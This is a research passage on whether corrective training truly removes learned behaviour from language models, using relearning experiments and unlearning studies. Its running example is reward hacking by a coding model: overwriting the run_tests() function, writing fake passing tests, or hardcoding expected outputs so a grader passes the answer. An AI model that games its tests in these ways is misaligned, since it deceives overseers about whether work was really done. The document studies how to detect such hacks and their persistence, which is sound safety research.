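For reward hacking, the experimenter can likewise save checkpoints throughout the correction and pick one that hacks about as often as the comparison model. Measuring such low rates takes many answers. At a rate of 0.1%, a thousand answers contain one hack on average, so a sample that size could easily contain none or three. Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems before training began, about a million in all.

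In Deng and colleagues' runs, a higher starting rate of hacking did not reliably bring an earlier onset, so matching two models' starting rates exactly does not make them equally likely to start hacking soon. It also means that a simple formula, such as adding a fixed number of steps for each percentage point of difference, can't correct for unequal starting rates. One reason may be that hacks on some problems can encourage further hacking much more than hacks on others, and a model's overall rate doesn't show which problems it hacks on.

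### Equal training on the same problems

Before relearning starts, the corrected model has been through two stages of training that the original checkpoint has not. Those stages may have improved its programming or made its answers less varied. Either change could affect how quickly it learns any hack, including one absent from its earlier training.

The remedy is to train the comparison model in the same environment with the loophole closed. It works on the same problems for the same number of steps, but its grader runs only the real tests, so overwriting them earns no reward. It then goes through the same correction as the other model, even though it has nothing to correct.

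The comparison model should also receive the correction, because corrections can themselves slow relearning. The safety examples in He and colleagues' insecure-code experiment probably did this, but the experiment compared the corrected model only with the original. A third model, trained on the safety examples but not on insecure code beforehand, would have shown how much those examples slowed learning. If it had learned insecure code more slowly than the corrected model, the earlier insecure-code training would have left a head start after all.

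Skill at honest programming affects the speed of hacking because it changes how much a hack stands out. In the environment that Deng and colleagues used, any answer that compiles earns 0.5 points, and it earns 3 more if it passes either the real tests or the model's own fake ones. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others on the same problem:

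advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a model writes 16 answers that all compile, and one is a hack while the other 15 fail, the hack alone earns 3.5 points and gets a large positive advantage. If 12 of the other 15 solve the problem honestly, they also earn 3.5 points, and the hack's advantage is only about an eighth as large. A model that solves most problems honestly is therefore reinforced much less for each hack. Deng and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why hacking took over earlier when training began with the easy problems. The hard problems then came later, when there were few honest solutions to compete with the hacks.

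The two models should solve about the same share of problems honestly when relearning begins. Training both in the same environment does not guarantee this. If one model spent the first stage overwriting its tests, training put little pressure on it to program better, so it may need extra training in solving problems honestly to catch up.

The optimizer can carry over information from earlier training too. AdamW, a common choice, keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to set the size and direction of each weight change. With the settings Deng and colleagues used, one of these averages covers roughly the last 100 steps. If the corrected model resumed with its old averages while the comparison model started with none, the difference could last throughout a 30-step relearning run. The simplest solution is to reset the optimizer for both models.

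The learning-rate schedule can also distort the comparison. Deng and colleagues raised the rate over the first ten steps and then lowered it along a cosine curve. On a 200-step schedule of this kind, the rate falls to about 62% of its peak by step 90. A model that takes 90 steps to start hacking would therefore do its last steps of learning at a lower rate than one that takes 30, which exaggerates the gap between them. The slow start adds a few steps to both times, which pulls their ratio toward 1. A constant learning rate avoids both distortions.

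### A hack that neither model has seen

The corrected model may still learn faster for some reason that these controls miss. To check, the experimenter can train fresh copies of both models in an environment with a different loophole that neither has encountered before. If the corrected model also learns the new hack faster, part of its speed in relearning the old hack comes from something other than having retained it.

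Suppose the two models take these numbers of steps to reach hack onset:

| | Corrected model | Comparison model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old hack | 30 | 90 | 0.33 |
| New hack | 60 | 80 | 0.75 |

The raw ratio of 0.33 suggests that the corrected model kept much of the old hack. But it also learned the new hack in three quarters of the comparison model's time. Dividing 0.33 by 0.75 to adjust for this gives 0.44, which lowers the savings from 0.67 to 0.56. Most of the advantage remains, so the model's history with the old hack still seems to matter.

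If the corrected model had instead needed 60 steps to learn the old hack, the raw ratio would be 0.67 and the adjusted one 0.89. About two thirds of the apparent savings would come from the model learning hacks faster in general.

The division assumes that a general advantage shortens all learning times by the same proportion. The advantage might instead save a fixed number of steps. The corrected model saved 20 steps on the new hack, and subtracting those from the comparison model's 90 leaves 70, which gives a ratio of 30 / 70 = 0.43. The two assumptions happen to agree here, but they can give different results when the new hack is much easier or harder than the old one. A good new hack is therefore one that the comparison model takes about as long to learn as the old one.

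A more serious problem is that learning one hack may make a model readier to try others. Lu and colleagues' unrepaired model exploited one kind of loophole that it had never met in training. If the correction left this general readiness in place, the corrected model would learn the new hack quickly, and dividing by the new-hack ratio would discard part of what the test is meant to detect. The adjusted ratio measures only what is specific to the old hack, so the report should give both the raw and adjusted ratios. A raw ratio of 0.4 and a new-hack ratio of 0.4 would give an adjusted ratio of 1, but this should not reassure a developer, because the general readiness may remain.

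### How many runs a comparison needs

Onset varies between runs of the same recipe because each run samples different answers, so the first hacks appear at different times. Data from Deng and colleagues give a rough idea of how many runs a comparison needs. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. For each of eight recipes, they trained Qwen3-4B ten times, split the runs at random into two groups of five, and compared the groups' median onsets. They repeated the split 100 times.

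The two medians differed by 23.5% on average. For seven of the recipes, the difference was between 9% and 45%. The other recipe, which had a lower learning rate, showed no difference, probably because none of its runs reached 50%. Deng and colleagues record such runs as reaching onset at the final step. Five runs were not even enough to rank the recipes reliably, as the two groups' rankings had a correlation of only 0.67.

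An average gap of 23.5% implies a certain error in each median. Let *s* be the standard deviation of a five-run median, as a fraction of the true value. If the errors are roughly normal, two independent medians differ on average by 2*s*/√π, or about 1.13*s*. Setting this equal to 0.235 gives *s* ≈ 0.21. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs *n*, so

*s*(*n*) ≈ 0.21 × √(5/*n*)

The ratio of two medians has a relative error of √2 × *s*(*n*). The adjusted ratio uses four medians, which raises its error to 2 × *s*(*n*). Applied to the invented example, with the calculation done on a logarithmic scale, this gives the following approximate 95% ranges:

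| Runs per model and hack | Old-hack ratio (0.33) | New-hack ratio (0.75) | Adjusted ratio (0.44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19–0.59 | 0.42–1.34 | 0.20–1.01 |
| 10 | 0.22–0.50 | 0.50–1.13 | 0.25–0.79 |
| 20 | 0.25–0.44 | 0.56–1.00 | 0.30–0.67 |

Five runs are enough to show that the corrected model relearns the old hack faster than the comparison model learns it. Showing that it still has an advantage after the adjustment takes about ten runs, and showing that it learns the new hack faster takes 20 or more. Smaller effects need far more runs, and a single run of each model could support almost any conclusion.

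These rough numbers hold only if relearning varies as much, in proportion, as first learning does. They are also averages over recipes, and the recipe with the 45% gap would need three to four times as many runs for the same precision. A few pilot runs with the planned recipe would give a better estimate.

Repeating the relearning run from a single corrected model captures only part of the variation. The original hack training and the correction also involve chance, so a second model trained the same way might keep more or less of the hack. To draw a conclusion about a correction method rather than one model, the experimenter has to repeat all three stages.

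### A test in the "overwrite tests" environment

The example of a model that defines its own run_tests has a real counterpart in an open environment called "overwrite tests", which contains 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. In each prompt, the model is told that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution, but it isn't shown the function or told that it can replace it. Before training, Qwen3-4B tries to replace the function in about 0.09% of its answers. In reinforcement learning with the loophole open, it usually discovers the trick and hacks regularly within 80 to 100 steps, which leaves plenty of room for a corrected model to relearn the hack faster.

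A full test could use three kinds of model, all starting from the same Qwen3-4B checkpoint:

| Model | First stage | Second stage | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 200 steps with the loophole open | Correction, with the loophole closed | The model under test |
| Clean | 200 steps with the loophole closed | The same correction | The main comparison |
| Original | None | None | Checking that onset comes at the usual time |

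The prompts are the same whether the loophole is open or closed, so the clean model's prompts also mention run_tests().

1. Divide the problems into two halves, one for the first two stages and one for relearning. The corrected model then cannot gain from remembering its hacks on particular problems.
2. Train ten corrected and ten clean models, each with its own random seed. Confirm that the first stage has brought the future corrected models to a high hacking rate.
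3. Save a checkpoint every ten steps during the correction. Choose one at which the corrected model hacks about as often as the clean model from the same step, and solves about as many problems honestly. If no such pair exists, test several checkpoints and report how the result changes with the starting rate.
4. Reset the optimizer and use a constant learning rate. If the earlier stages trained a small set of added weights, as Deng and colleagues did, merge these into the model and start every run with a new set.
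5. Train one copy of each model with the overwriting loophole open, and a second copy with a new loophole. Give both kinds of model the same problems in the same order.
6. Record the onset for each run, and stop at 400 steps if hacking never reaches 50%. Count those runs as "more than 400" and compare medians, since an average would depend on where the experimenter chose to stop.
7. Calculate the old-hack ratio, the new-hack ratio and the adjusted ratio, each with its range of error.

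Deng and colleagues also built a suitable new loophole using the same pool of problems. The prompt asks for the shortest code that passes the visible examples, and the grader accepts any program that passes them, so a model can write the expected outputs into its program instead of solving the problem. Deng and colleagues count an answer as a hack only if it passes all the visible examples and none of the hidden tests, so that a genuine attempt with a small bug isn't counted.

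Their definition of overwriting is broader and includes fake tests that fail to help, as well as fake tests attached to a correct solution. This suits a relearning test, because a model that tampers with its tests again has gone back to the old behavior even where it would have passed without tampering. But the experimenter should report successful hacks separately, since a corrected model might start attempting hacks again before it relearns how to make them work.

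Each step scores 256 answers, 16 for each of 16 problems. With so few problems in a batch, the hacking rate can cross 50% for one step by luck and fall back. Averaging over five steps would make these chance crossings less common without making a 30-step relearning time too imprecise. The same curves show when hacking reached 10% or 20%, and the ratio may differ at those levels. For example, a corrected model might produce its first hacks early, but its hacking rate might then rise no faster than the clean model's.

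The experiment needs a substantial but not prohibitive amount of computing. The 20 main models need 40 training runs before the test and 40 relearning runs, and the original model needs ten more, for a total of 90. Deng and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-4B each took about 49 hours on an A100 chip. At that rate, the 90 runs would take around 4,400 hours, half of what Deng and colleagues used for their dataset. With the 0.6-billion-parameter version of the model, the total would be about 1,200 hours.

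These comparisons test only one training recipe. Deng and colleagues found that drawing more answers per problem can make hacking start earlier, because rare hacks turn up sooner. That might help the clean model more than the corrected one if the clean model's main difficulty is finding the hack. Repeating the relearning runs with 32 answers per problem would show whether the ratio holds.

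## Whether relearning time tracks what the network still represents

A well-matched comparison can show that a corrected model relearns a hack faster than it should, but not why. The usual explanation is that the network still represents the old behavior, meaning its internal activations still carry the information the behavior depends on. If so, relearning should be quick while that information survives and slow down as it disappears. Nobody can check this directly for test overwriting, because nobody knows exactly what information to look for.

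In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues tested whether relearning time tracks what the network still represents, using an artificial grammar whose rules they had written.

### A grammar with half its rules deleted

The grammar builds each sequence by starting with one of 24 symbols and replacing every symbol with a pair of symbols, four times in a row, which gives 16 tokens. At each level, a symbol has six possible replacements, and the grammar picks one at random. The six pairs work like synonyms for the symbol. No pair belongs to two symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the 16 tokens to every choice that produced them.

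Luo and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next token in these sequences. They then deleted three of the six replacements for every symbol at every level and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. The deletion reduced the number of sequences the grammar allows from about 11 trillion to about 344 million. This second stage introduced no new rules and did not explicitly penalize the deleted ones, which stopped appearing in the data.

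To measure behavior, the researchers had the model write thousands of sequences, worked out which rules it had used, and calculated the share of deleted rules at each level. This share was about one half before the second stage.

To measure representation, they took a sequence written with the kept rules and rewrote one of its symbols with a deleted synonym. The two versions mean the same thing and have the same possible endings, so a network that still represents the deleted rule should process them almost identically. Let *x* be the original sequence, *Rx* the altered one, and *h* the network's standardized activations near the end of the sequence, a list of *d* numbers. The score is

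*q* = average of *h*(*x*) · *h*(*Rx*) / *d*

A score near 1 means the network represents the deleted rule as equivalent to the kept ones. The researchers replaced the symbol with a different one to get a lower reference point.

### Fast suppression and slow decay

The deleted rules soon disappeared from the model's output, starting with those at the bottom level. The time this took was proportional to 3^(ℓ/2) for level ℓ, so the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. Meanwhile, *q* stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training.

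In the long interval between, the model no longer used the deleted rules in its output but could still process text that used them. When the earlier part of a sequence used deleted rules, the model predicted a continuation written in kept rules about as well as the grammar allows. Even when prompted with a first half that mixed kept and deleted rules, it wrote nearly all of the second half with kept rules.

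The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate η. Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, makes each weight change roughly as large as η. If the data keep pushing a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about η*t* in *t* steps. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel, and the weight moves only about η√*t*. The number of steps needed to travel a distance *c* is therefore

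steady push: *t* = *c* / η

random drift: *t* = (*c* / η)²

Runs at three learning rates fitted both formulas. Tripling the rate made the deleted rules disappear from the output three times as fast and the representations decay nine times as fast. This suggests that the training data push the old behavior out of the output, while the representations decay through accumulated noise. A lower learning rate therefore widens the gap between suppression and decay. At a tenth of the rate, suppression should take 10 times as long and decay 100 times as long.

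Another experiment supports the role of noise. Luo and colleagues changed the training objective so that it ignored any wrong token once its probability was about 3,000 times lower than that of the model's top choice. The share of deleted rules then leveled off at a small value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay.

The researchers could also control the decay of the representations without affecting the output much. Pulling the weights gently back toward their earlier values delayed the decay, and a strong enough pull preserved the representations for the whole run. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights toward zero, destroyed them sooner when it was strong. In every case the deleted rules disappeared from the output at the same speed. Two corrected models can therefore behave alike after equal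 training but differ greatly in what they represent.

### How quickly the deleted rules return

To test relearning, Luo and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout the second stage and retrained each one on the full grammar. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the choices at a given level, close to their 50% share in the full grammar. As a baseline, they trained a network with random weights on the same data.

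After suppression but before the representations decayed, the model relearned the upper three levels much faster than the random network learned them, and its advantage was larger at higher levels. By the last checkpoint, the representations had decayed, and the model relearned only the top level faster than the random network and took longer on the other three. This is a single run, but it broadly supports the usual explanation, since most of the head start was lost along with the representations.

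The match was far from exact, however, because relearning time had already started to rise while the representations were still intact. This was probably because training kept making the deleted rules less probable long after they had stopped appearing in the output. Suppose one checkpoint gives an old answer a probability of one in 10,000 and a later checkpoint gives it one in 100 million. A sample of a few hundred outputs from either checkpoint would probably contain no old answers. But bringing the answer back to even odds means raising its log-odds by 9.2 for the first checkpoint and 18.4 for the second. If retraining raises the log-odds at a steady pace, the later checkpoint takes twice as long, even if its representations haven't changed.

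The altered training objective could help separate these causes, because it limits how strongly training suppresses the deleted rules without slowing the decay of the representations. If relearning time stayed flat across the early checkpoints trained with this objective, deeper suppression would account for the early rise under the original objective.

The bottom level is a clearer exception. Its rules specify only which tokens can be adjacent, and the random network learned them in fewer steps than the corrected model needed to undo the suppression, even while the corrected model's representations were intact. On Ebbinghaus's scale, the corrected model's savings would be negative.

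The random network is also a questionable baseline, because it has to learn the kept rules as well as the deleted ones. Some of the corrected model's advantage at the upper levels may come from already knowing the kept rules, much as Marosi and Antal's models learned to respond to check quickly because they already knew the rest of chess. A network trained only on the reduced grammar would be a fairer baseline. It would also have learned to avoid the deleted pairs, so the corrected model might not seem slow in comparison at the bottom level.

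### French sentences and a fairer baseline

Luo and colleagues did include such a baseline in an experiment with natural language. They trained a transformer with 34 million parameters on passages in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, then continued training on English alone. The model stopped producing French long before step 100. To track its representations, the researchers compared its activations on French sentences with its activations on the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two sets of activations became more similar after about step 100, which suggests that the model was losing its representation of French.

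They then trained four checkpoints on the bilingual text again, along with a model that had seen only English. The checkpoint from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately. Checkpoints from step 1,000 onward needed significantly more training, almost as much as the English-only model. A randomly initialized network needed even more, so most of the later checkpoints' advantage over that network came from knowing English.

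Relearning speed and representation agreed well here, probably in part because of what the researchers measured. They gave the model the first token of a French sentence and tracked how well it predicted the rest. This leaves out the model's choice of which language to write in, which the English-only training had suppressed most directly. If they had counted how often the model wrote French on its own, relearning time might have risen early, as it did for the grammar.

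The evidence is thinner for larger models. When Luo and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models on Python code with only one style of indentation or string formatting, they saw a similar delay between suppression and decay in some cases but not others. They did not study reinforcement learning. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's activations on the same text before and after unlearning, and found that they were nearly unchanged through the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the later ones. This fits the period after suppression and before decay, but overall similarity is a crude measure because activations can stay almost the same while losing the small part that identifies one fact.

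### A secret that returns in one to three steps

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, measured both representation and relearning time in a very small transformer that had memorized a launch code. They found that recall of the code depended on one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. Changing that head's weights cut the probability of the code from 1.000 to 0.0001. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the head's activations, and it could still tell text containing the code from other text with 100% accuracy. The probe result was the same for other unlearning methods, including RMU and negative preference optimization.

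Rupa and Andy tested relearning by training the model on the secret alone until it gave the secret a probability above 90%. This took one to three steps after every edit, and two steps for the unedited model.

These numbers can't rank the edits. The unedited model could already recite the secret, so it had nothing to relearn. Its score of two steps is effectively the lowest meaningful one, because an edit that scored one would appear to have left more of the secret in the model than was there before. The test also counts only whole steps, so a model that barely misses the threshold after one step gets the same score as one that barely reaches it after two. Each step was also large, with a learning rate about three times the peak rate used in the model's original training.

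Chance could easily move a result by a step or two. In another relearning run, the unedited model took one step and an edited model took five. Rupa and Andy describe the edited model as five times slower but don't claim it strongly resists relearning.

A finer test would use a much lower learning rate and record the probability of the secret after every step. If relearning time scales with the learning rate as suppression did in the grammar, relearning that took one to three steps would take roughly 100 to 300 at a hundredth of the rate. Repeating the test with several random seeds would show which differences are real, and running it on a model that had never seen the secret would provide a baseline for slow relearning.

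The probe scored 100% after every edit, so it couldn't be used to rank them either. Rupa and Andy point out that a probe trained on a single secret is almost guaranteed to reach this score, because it only has to recognize one particular string. Neither relearning speed nor probe score varied enough to show whether one tracks the other, although fast relearning and a perfect probe score seem to agree here.

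### Choosing which representation to measure

A better probe can still track something that the behavior doesn't use. Rupa and Andy trained one to recognize memorized passages in Pythia-70M, a small language model, and tested it on passages left out of the probe's training. At one layer, its accuracy was 44 percentage points higher on memorized text than on comparable text the model hadn't memorized. After the direction the probe relied on was removed, its accuracy was 19 points lower on the memorized text. But the model could still recite the passages nearly as well as before, and the signal was back two layers later. An unlearning method that removed only this direction would appear successful when tested with a probe at that layer, but there is little reason to expect it to slow relearning.

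Plantinga and colleagues connect representation to relearning speed more directly in their speech-recognition experiments. They compared how a model switched from German to French and several other models internally organized the same 500 German recordings. They measured similarity on a scale where 0% is the similarity between a French-only and a German-only model, and 100% is the similarity between two models trained on the same language. The switched model's first four layers scored 8.3% when compared with a German model. A control model that had started with English instead of German scored 6.3%, and the error ranges overlapped widely.

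Relearning speed separated the control from the formerly German model much more clearly than the internal trace did. The control had three quarters as much of the trace as the formerly German model, but only about an eighth as large a head start over a French-only model. Most of the trace probably reflected sounds that English and German share, which did little to speed up learning German.

A more specific measure agreed better with relearning speed. Plantinga and colleagues trained probes to identify individual speech sounds from the lost language. Across six pairs of languages, the probes did better in the early and middle layers of models that had once known the language than in the same layers of the controls. Replacing the earliest layers also reduced the relearning advantage more than replacing later ones did. The replacement result is stronger evidence than a correlation because it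 shows that the advantage depended on the layers where the probes found a trace of the language.

### When speed and representation agree

The grammar results make more sense if relearning has two costs. The model has to undo the suppression, and it has to rebuild whatever representations it has lost. A model that never learned the behavior pays neither cost but has to build the representations for the first time. With invented numbers, the totals might look like this:

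| Behavior | Steps to undo suppression | Steps to rebuild | Relearning time | First learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to learn, still represented | 30 | 0 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Hard to learn, still represented, corrected for longer | 300 | 0 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Hard to learn, no longer represented | 30 | 1,000 | 1,030 | 1,000 |
| Easy to learn, still represented | 30 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Easy to learn, no longer represented | 30 | 10 | 40 | 10 |

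Undoing suppression and rebuilding a lost representation may overlap in practice, so adding their training steps is a simplification, but it shows when relearning time is informative. If a behavior is hard to learn, rebuilding its representation takes far more steps than undoing any ordinary suppression, so relearning time is a good indicator of whether the representation survives. If the behavior is easy to learn, undoing suppression takes most of the steps, so relearning takes about the same time either way.

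Relearning speed is therefore more likely to underestimate what a network still represents than to overestimate it. If a corrected model relearns much faster than a well-matched baseline, something useful has probably survived, but if it relearns slowly, the representation may be gone or the correction may only have suppressed the behavior more strongly. Training designed to slow relearning can exploit this ambiguity, though in the grammar case ordinary training produced it without being designed to.

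Overwriting tests is probably an easy behavior for a capable coding model, so the time needed to relearn it would depend mostly on how deeply it was suppressed. A developer who kept correcting the model could see relearning time rise steadily and mistake this for progress toward removal.

The developer can check for this by saving some of the model's hacks before the correction and tracking the probability that the model gives them afterward. This probability can still be measured long after the hacks stop appearing in samples. The developer can also save honest solutions at the same time as a control, because a general change in coding style would make both kinds of answer less likely. If relearning time rises as the saved hacks become less probable, while probes of the network's activations show no change, the longer correction has probably strengthened the suppression without removing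 what produced the hack.

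## Recovery of details that were never retaught

Relearning time depends partly on how strongly a correction suppressed the behavior, so it can be a misleading measure of what the model retains. Another test, which relies less on timing, is to retrain the corrected model on one part of the old behavior and check whether other parts return. Details that return although the relearning data did not contain them are called untaught specifics.

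Suppose the coding model learned two hacks before its correction. It sometimes overwrote run_tests and sometimes wrote to a file named zq_cache_17.txt, which a faulty grader read as a passing result. Another team later retrains the corrected model only on examples of overwritten tests. If the model starts writing to zq_cache_17.txt again, it must have kept the name, because the new examples don't mention the file.

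When a test covers details that were never retaught, the experimenter often doesn't need a comparison model, because they can work out in advance how a model with no memory of the behavior would score. It would get a four-option question right about a quarter of the time and would almost never produce the file name. The experimenter can also retrain for as long as necessary, because examples of one hack can't teach the other hack's file name. Hu and colleagues used the same logic when they kept invented book titles out of their relearning data.

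The inference fails if the model could have guessed the detail or generalized to it from the parts it was retaught. It also works in only one direction, because a detail that doesn't return may still be in the weights, and experiments on very small networks show why.

### Random associations in a small network

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a network to map each of 100 random strings of ten 0s and 1s to another random string. No rule connects the paired strings, so knowing some pairs doesn't help in guessing the rest. After 1,300 passes, the network had learned all 100 pairs. Hinton and Plaut then "blurred" what it had learned by training it on five new random pairs for 400 passes, without rehearsing the old ones.

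Retraining the network on 50 of the original pairs at first improved the other 50 almost as much as the retrained ones. Even when only ten were retrained, the remaining 90 improved nearly as fast in the early passes.

They attribute this to the network spreading each pair over many weights. Learning the five new pairs changed those weights, and practice on any of the old pairs moves them back toward their earlier values, which helps the other old pairs too. Some of the early gain might also have come from correcting a bias that the five new pairs could have added to every output. Retraining on ten fresh random pairs would show how much of the gain came from that correction.

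A network with two inputs and one output, the weighted sum *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, illustrates the geometry. It has learned the correct outputs for two input vectors, *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (0.6, 0.8). Forgetting then shifts the weights by a vector *v* of length 1 in a random direction. The error on *a* becomes *v* · *a*, and its expected square is 0.50.

Next, the network relearns *b* completely, with no practice on *a*. Gradient descent moves the weights only along the direction of *b*, so it removes the part of *v* that lies along *b*. What remains is the part along the perpendicular direction, *u* = (0.8, −0.6). The expected squared error on *a* becomes

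E[(*v* · *u*)²] × (*u* · *a*)² = 0.50 × 0.8² = 0.32

Relearning *b* therefore removes 36% of the expected squared error on *a*. This fraction is the square of the overlap between the inputs, (*a* · *b*)² = 0.6² = 0.36, so relearning *b* would remove none of the error if the inputs were perpendicular.

This is only an average, and relearning *b* helps *a* for about three in five directions of forgetting. But if the shift were (0, 1), the answer to *a* would still be correct after forgetting, and relearning *b* would raise the squared error on *a* from 0 to 0.23.

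The benefit adds up when the network practices many pairs. For inputs made of random 0s and 1s, Hinton and Plaut calculated that a small amount of practice on one pair gives another pair, on average, a quarter of the benefit of practicing that pair directly. If the network practices *m* pairs together, the improvement on an unpracticed pair, relative to a practiced one, starts at

0.25*m* / (1 + 0.25(*m* − 1))

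This comes to 0.94 for 50 pairs and 0.77 for ten. The calculation assumes a network without hidden layers and applies only to the start of retraining, because the transfer fades as practice continues. An experimenter should therefore track the details that are not retaught throughout a relearning run, since a single check at the end could miss an early recovery.

### When relearning makes the rest worse

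Stone and Jupp proved in *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) that this kind of recovery becomes more likely as a network gains weights, provided that forgetting consists of random drift. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (2008), they found that relearning some associations makes the others worse on average in simple networks like the one above if forgetting instead shrinks all the weights toward zero by the same factor.

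In the two-input network, for example, let the correct output for *b* be 1 and the correct output for *a* be 1 or −1 with equal probability. If forgetting halves both weights, all outputs are half what they should be, so the squared error on *a* is 0.25. Relearning *b* raises the output for *b* from 0.5 to 1 and, because the inputs overlap, also raises the output for *a* by 0.3.

- If the correct output for *a* is 1, the network's output rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the squared error falls to 0.04.
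- If it is −1, the output goes from −0.5 to −0.2, and the squared error rises to 0.64.

The average is 0.34, which is worse than before relearning.

If *r* is the fraction of each weight that survives, the expected damage is proportional to (1 − *r*)². Under mild conditions, the probability that relearning does harm approaches 1 as the network grows. Stone and Jupp also simulated a network with 100 inputs that relearned 50 of its 100 associations. The squared error on each of the other 50 rose by about (1 − *r*)², roughly doubling the error that forgetting had caused.

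Doubling the halved weights would restore both answers exactly, so nothing has been lost in this case. Failure to recover a detail therefore does not prove that it was removed, and a tester who relearned *b* and saw the error on *a* rise would be wrong to conclude that *a* was gone.

The human evidence is mixed too. Stone and Jupp cite an experiment in which people learned the layout of a scrambled keyboard and partly forgot it. Relearning some of the letter positions improved their memory of the others. But other relearning studies found no such benefit, and people who see part of a list they once learned often recall less of the rest.

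### Why corrective training fits neither model

Each update in a correction pushes the weights in a direction that makes the old behavior less likely, so the changes are not random drift. A correction also changes some weights much more than others, rather than shrinking them all by the same factor, and it usually teaches a replacement behavior at the same time.

How much comes back probably depends on whether the correction suppressed the parts of the old behavior together or separately. The same two-input network gives these results:

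| Change to the weights | Squared error on *a* before relearning *b* | After relearning *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Random shift of length 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Both weights halved | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Shift of length 1 that lowers both outputs equally | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Shift of length 1 that raises one output and lowers the other equally | 0.20 | 0.51 |

A correction that discourages hacking in general might resemble the shift that lowers both outputs. If so, relearning one hack would undo most of the suppression of the others. If the correction handled each hack differently, relearning one might have no effect on the others or even suppress them further.

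Standard unlearning seems to suppress many facts together. Xiao and colleagues split Llama-3.1-8B's activations on forgotten material into components and ranked them by how much they varied across that material. Unlearning mainly changed the few components that varied most. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change in those components, but much less in the others. Since many facts share the high-variance components, repairing them for some facts should help recover the rest.

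### Facts that cannot be guessed from one another

Deeb and Roger built a test for language models on this principle in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. Their definition of removal rests on a thought experiment. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 instead, and a developer trained a model on that fact and then made the model unlearn it. If unlearning truly removes the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from those of a model that had learned and unlearned 1948. With *Y* as the answer, θ as the trained weights and *U* as the unlearning method, removal means

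I(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition works only for facts that nobody could infer from the rest of the training data.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by retraining. They divided each set of facts into five parts of 157 questions and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five. They then retrained it on four parts and tested it on the fifth. One set covered the years of twentieth-century events, another came from MMLU, and a third from WMDP. To prevent one WMDP question from revealing the answer to another, they cut about 3,000 questions on biology and cybersecurity down to 785.

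They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other text, and training on wrong answers. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts the model learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Much of the accuracy returned even when RMU was strong enough to reduce the model's accuracy on unrelated questions to 25%. Most of the forgotten facts were therefore still in the weights, unless retraining on the other four parts helped the model guess the fifth.

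The result was different for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, taught the model these facts and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was again high after RMU, but below 35% after the other two methods. Guessing would give at least 25%, so the model may have recovered almost nothing after those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse, but they tested only this set of fine-tuned facts.

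If that explanation is right, a correction might remove the details of a reward hack that a model picks up late in training, because such a hack may be more like an invented birthday than a historical date. Experiments with planted hacks would then make corrections look more thorough than they would be for knowledge from pretraining.

#### Checks on the method

Only the birthdays could be used to check whether retraining on some facts teaches a model the others. A model that had never learned the birthdays went through the same retraining, and its accuracy on the held-out ones reached at most 31.2%. That is close to chance, so the retraining taught it very little about them.

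There was no such model for the pretrained facts, and independence is easy to misjudge. Regularities in the answer options, like those in Feng and colleagues' test on invented authors, could explain part of the 88%, but probably not most of the accuracy that returned.

Even a small flaw in the data can change the result. An earlier version of the birthday set accidentally contained a few duplicate names with different birthdays, and retraining with that version recovered the unlearned information. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, most of the information unlearned through gradient ascent or training on wrong answers no longer came back.

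The researchers also checked whether the test could detect knowledge that was certainly still there. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on birthdays, until the model answered 98% correctly. They then froze those layers, which kept the knowledge in place, and trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays while keeping others. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the other unlearned birthdays to 83%. The test therefore detected the hidden knowledge even though the model had learned to hide particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general.

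#### Later replications

Xiao and colleagues used the same design on Llama-3.1-8B. These are their results for RMU, all on facts that were absent from the retraining data:

| Facts | Original model | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 88% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
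| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% |

The last column leaves out the accuracy that survived unlearning, which makes it a stricter measure than the recovery rate. By this measure, most of the lost accuracy returned in each case. When Xiao and colleagues combined RMU with two techniques that steer unlearning away from the shared components, accuracy on the years rose only from 31.7% to 33.7%. The combined method may have removed the model's knowledge of the years, or hidden it in a way that retraining on other facts does not undo.

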